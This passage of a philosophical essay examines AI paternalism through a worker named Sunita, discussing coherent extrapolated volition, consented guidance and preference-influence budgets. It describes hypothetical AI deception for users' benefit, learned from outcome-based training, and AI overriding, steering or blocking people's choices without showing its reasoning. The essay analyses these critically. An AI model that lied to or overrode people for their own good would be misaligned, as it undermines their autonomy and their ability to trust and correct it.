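In Sunita's case, the worker might arrive with a plan to get her into the sorting room and learn that she is afraid of the foreman there. The two might then agree to ask for a different foreman or for better pay for loading. But Sunita may instead say what she thinks the worker wants to hear, particularly if the worker controls a grant. An AI that talked to millions of people and knew which arguments moved each of them would have an even greater advantage over them. Deliberation protects Sunita only if she can say no without losing anything and her answer can change the plan.

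### Fred and the obedient genie

Yudkowsky argues that humans should not act on a guess about a friend's volition that the friend would not readily agree with. He thinks people are too bad at such guesses and too fond of interfering in one another's lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should not act on the guess. Nor should anyone believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. Yudkowsky calls the exceptions that society recognises, such as parents and children, dangerous.

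Yudkowsky does not apply the same rule to a genie. Suppose Fred makes a dangerous wish and the genie tries to explain the danger. Fred orders it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky denies that giving Fred such a genie would help him, and sees little moral difference between killing Fred with a genie and killing him with a bullet.

The example is convincing, but it shows only that the genie should refuse. Refusing to help someone is usually much milder than acting against them. A pharmacist who won't sell Fred poison still leaves him free to make his own plans.

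The difference shrinks as the genie becomes more powerful. If Fred's pharmacist turns him away, he can go to another. If a single AI controls most of what people can make, buy or build, its refusal to help with something may prevent them from doing it at all. An AI that declined to help Sunita stay at the factory could force her out without ordering her to leave.

### Do the limits work for everyone?

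Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would sometimes override people. Yudkowsky says that a person's immediate decision has some weight in their extrapolated volition, but may be overridden if their future self would predictably be horrified by it. As people become wiser and their decisions come closer to their volitions, their direct votes could decide instead. Until then, CEV restrains the AI partly by making it easier for distant extrapolations to block an action than to require one.

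This restraint would protect Sunita from an AI that tried to design her a new life for reasons she could not follow, but it would give her less protection from an AI that tried to stop her from doing something. For a person who wants to fast, wear a veil or refuse medical treatment, being stopped can be as serious an interference as being ordered to act. If the AI is mistaken, preventing an action is often safer than requiring one because it may leave other options open. But a woman stopped from entering a convent at twenty could not get back the years she would have spent there.

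An AI could instead carry out each person's extrapolated wishes only within that person's own life. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because its designers would have to decide permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. He argues that humankind acting together could later decide to give everyone separate control, but people who began with separate control could not undo it. When a questioner objected that CEV could coerce individuals, Yudkowsky conceded that he would be wrong to allow this if libertarians are right about coercion, but he still preferred the design that left the question open.

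That is a good argument against making a mistake permanent. It is less help to people whom the AI coerces before anyone changes the rules, and they might be a small minority with little influence over the change. Yudkowsky would like such an AI to provide something like emergency first aid, and to choose a few background rules instead of arranging every detail of people's lives. This would reduce the danger considerably, but he leaves it to extrapolated humankind to decide whether to adopt those rules, and he came to regard the rule favouring "don't" as optional too.

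Yudkowsky also thinks that CEV should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they might come to depend on it for answers and stop working out their own philosophies. The worry is reasonable, but withholding the reasoning would remove a useful check. The surest way to find out whether people would agree with an extrapolated wish is to explain it to them and ask. An AI that only predicted Sunita's agreement could keep acting on a wrong prediction, and she could not correct it.

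Errors also matter more when one system acts for everybody. A friend who misjudges Fred harms one person, but an AI that wrongly overrode 1 per cent of eight billion people would wrong 80 million. It would probably wrong many of them in the same way, because it would apply the same theory of adaptation each time.

### Deception for people's own good

An AI that cannot force people to do what is good for them might still trick them into it. Kazeev and Phan want developers to judge an AI's advice by its results, but they point out in *Position* that this creates what they call a paternalism loophole. If patients take their medicine more reliably when they overestimate how well it works, an AI trained only on their recovery will learn to exaggerate its benefits. It may also learn to hide facts from someone so that they abandon a hopeless business plan.

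An AI might falsely tell Sunita that the factory was about to dismiss everyone who loads tiles. She would apply for the sorting job, earn 200 rupees more a day and perhaps be glad she had moved. The AI would not have overridden her stated wish, because the lie would have changed it first. Training an AI on results alone does not reward an honest conversation over a lie that leads to the same job.

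Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the AI may do, so it may not lie to Sunita however much she would gain. They add that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humans would approve, whereas their rule would forbid the lie even then. Their rule is safer, because people who discover that an AI lies for their benefit cannot know which of its other statements to believe.

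Honesty alone does not protect a person's choices, though. An AI could openly tell Sunita that it was going to move her against her will. Kazeev and Phan also allow an AI to choose what to emphasise and when to reveal it, as an honest doctor might. A doctor may be kind to wait a day before discussing a frightening prognosis, but an AI that spent several years deciding which true facts about work Sunita heard first could steer her almost as effectively as one that lied.

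### Guidance that people have authorised

Consent could supply the authority missing from the argument for moving Sunita. *Positive Alignment*, by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI to help bring their current behaviour into line with their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. The paper compares a good AI adviser to a lawyer or doctor, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to them.

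Suppose a smoker asks an AI in January to stop ordering cigarettes for him, whatever he says later. In March he demands a packet. If the AI refuses, it goes against what he says now but follows his earlier instructions. This is much easier to defend than a refusal he never asked for. Refusing becomes harder to defend if he says in April that he has thought carefully and would rather smoke. If he has the final choice, he must be able to cancel the arrangement, perhaps after waiting a day or two so that he doesn't cancel it during a passing craving. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may resist what a user says for the sake of the user's longer-term flourishing.

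Authorisation works well for someone who already dislikes one of his desires. It does not help much with adaptive preferences, because people authorise guidance towards the goals they already have. Sunita might ask the AI to make her more patient, but she would have no reason to ask for help getting better pay if she thought her pay was fine. The AI could tell her that such help exists, but if it acted only on her authority, it would have to accept her answer.

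Some people, such as children, also need others to consent on their behalf. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in which parents could buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" for an AI from an educational charity. The parents would have consented to the package's values, but the child would not have. If the package taught a girl to expect less than her brothers, it could produce the kind of preference that Nussbaum worries about, even though the parents who bought it would be satisfied.

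### Systems that shape the wishes they serve

An AI may change people's wishes even if it never tries to. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran describe a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which changing their feeds altered the emotions they expressed, although nobody argued with them. The experiment measured emotions rather than settled wishes, but Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that people form preferences partly through the tools they use and the options they see. An AI that people consult every day can therefore hardly avoid influencing what they want.

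Kanwal and Tran therefore propose limits on that influence. An AI should not increase conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their future options open. The person should also endorse the result in hindsight. This last test has the same weakness as asking whether Sunita would regret her life, because the AI may have changed the person who is judging the result.

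A further limit is meant to prevent this. The AI compares a person's expected preferences under its plan with what they would have been under some baseline, such as very little intervention. It measures the gap at each step, adds the gaps together, and must keep the total within a budget:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ ≤ B

Here Δ₁ is the gap at the first step, t is the number of steps and B is the budget. The AI must also keep the gap below a fixed size at every step.

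Suppose Sunita's interest in sorting is 2 out of 10 and would stay there if the AI did nothing. Under the AI's plan, it rises to 3 in the first month, 4 in the second and 5 in the third, and stays at 5 for the rest of the year. The monthly gaps between the two levels are 1, 2 and then 3 for ten months, which add up to 33. If the budget is 20, the AI is not allowed to carry out the plan.

The limit would stop a company from using an AI to make Sunita want whatever the company sells. But it would also preserve any harm already in the baseline. Kanwal and Tran admit this, and say that where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, an AI may have to intervene to protect people's agency. They also discuss a stricter rule by Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI's plan must be at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. Inaction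 always passes this test, but the AI could not help Sunita if she might come to prefer that nothing had changed.

One could choose a fairer baseline, such as the preferences Sunita would have had if the sorting jobs had always been open to women. To decide which baseline is fair, the AI would again have to judge which options she should have had.

The formula also measures how far Sunita's wishes move but doesn't account for the cause. Her interest might rise from 2 to 5 because the AI sent her flattering messages every night, or because it persuaded the factory to open the sorting room to women and she saw her neighbours come home less tired. Both would use 33 points of the budget, although in the second case she has a new option and is free to ignore it. An AI with a budget of 20 would have to leave the sorting room closed.
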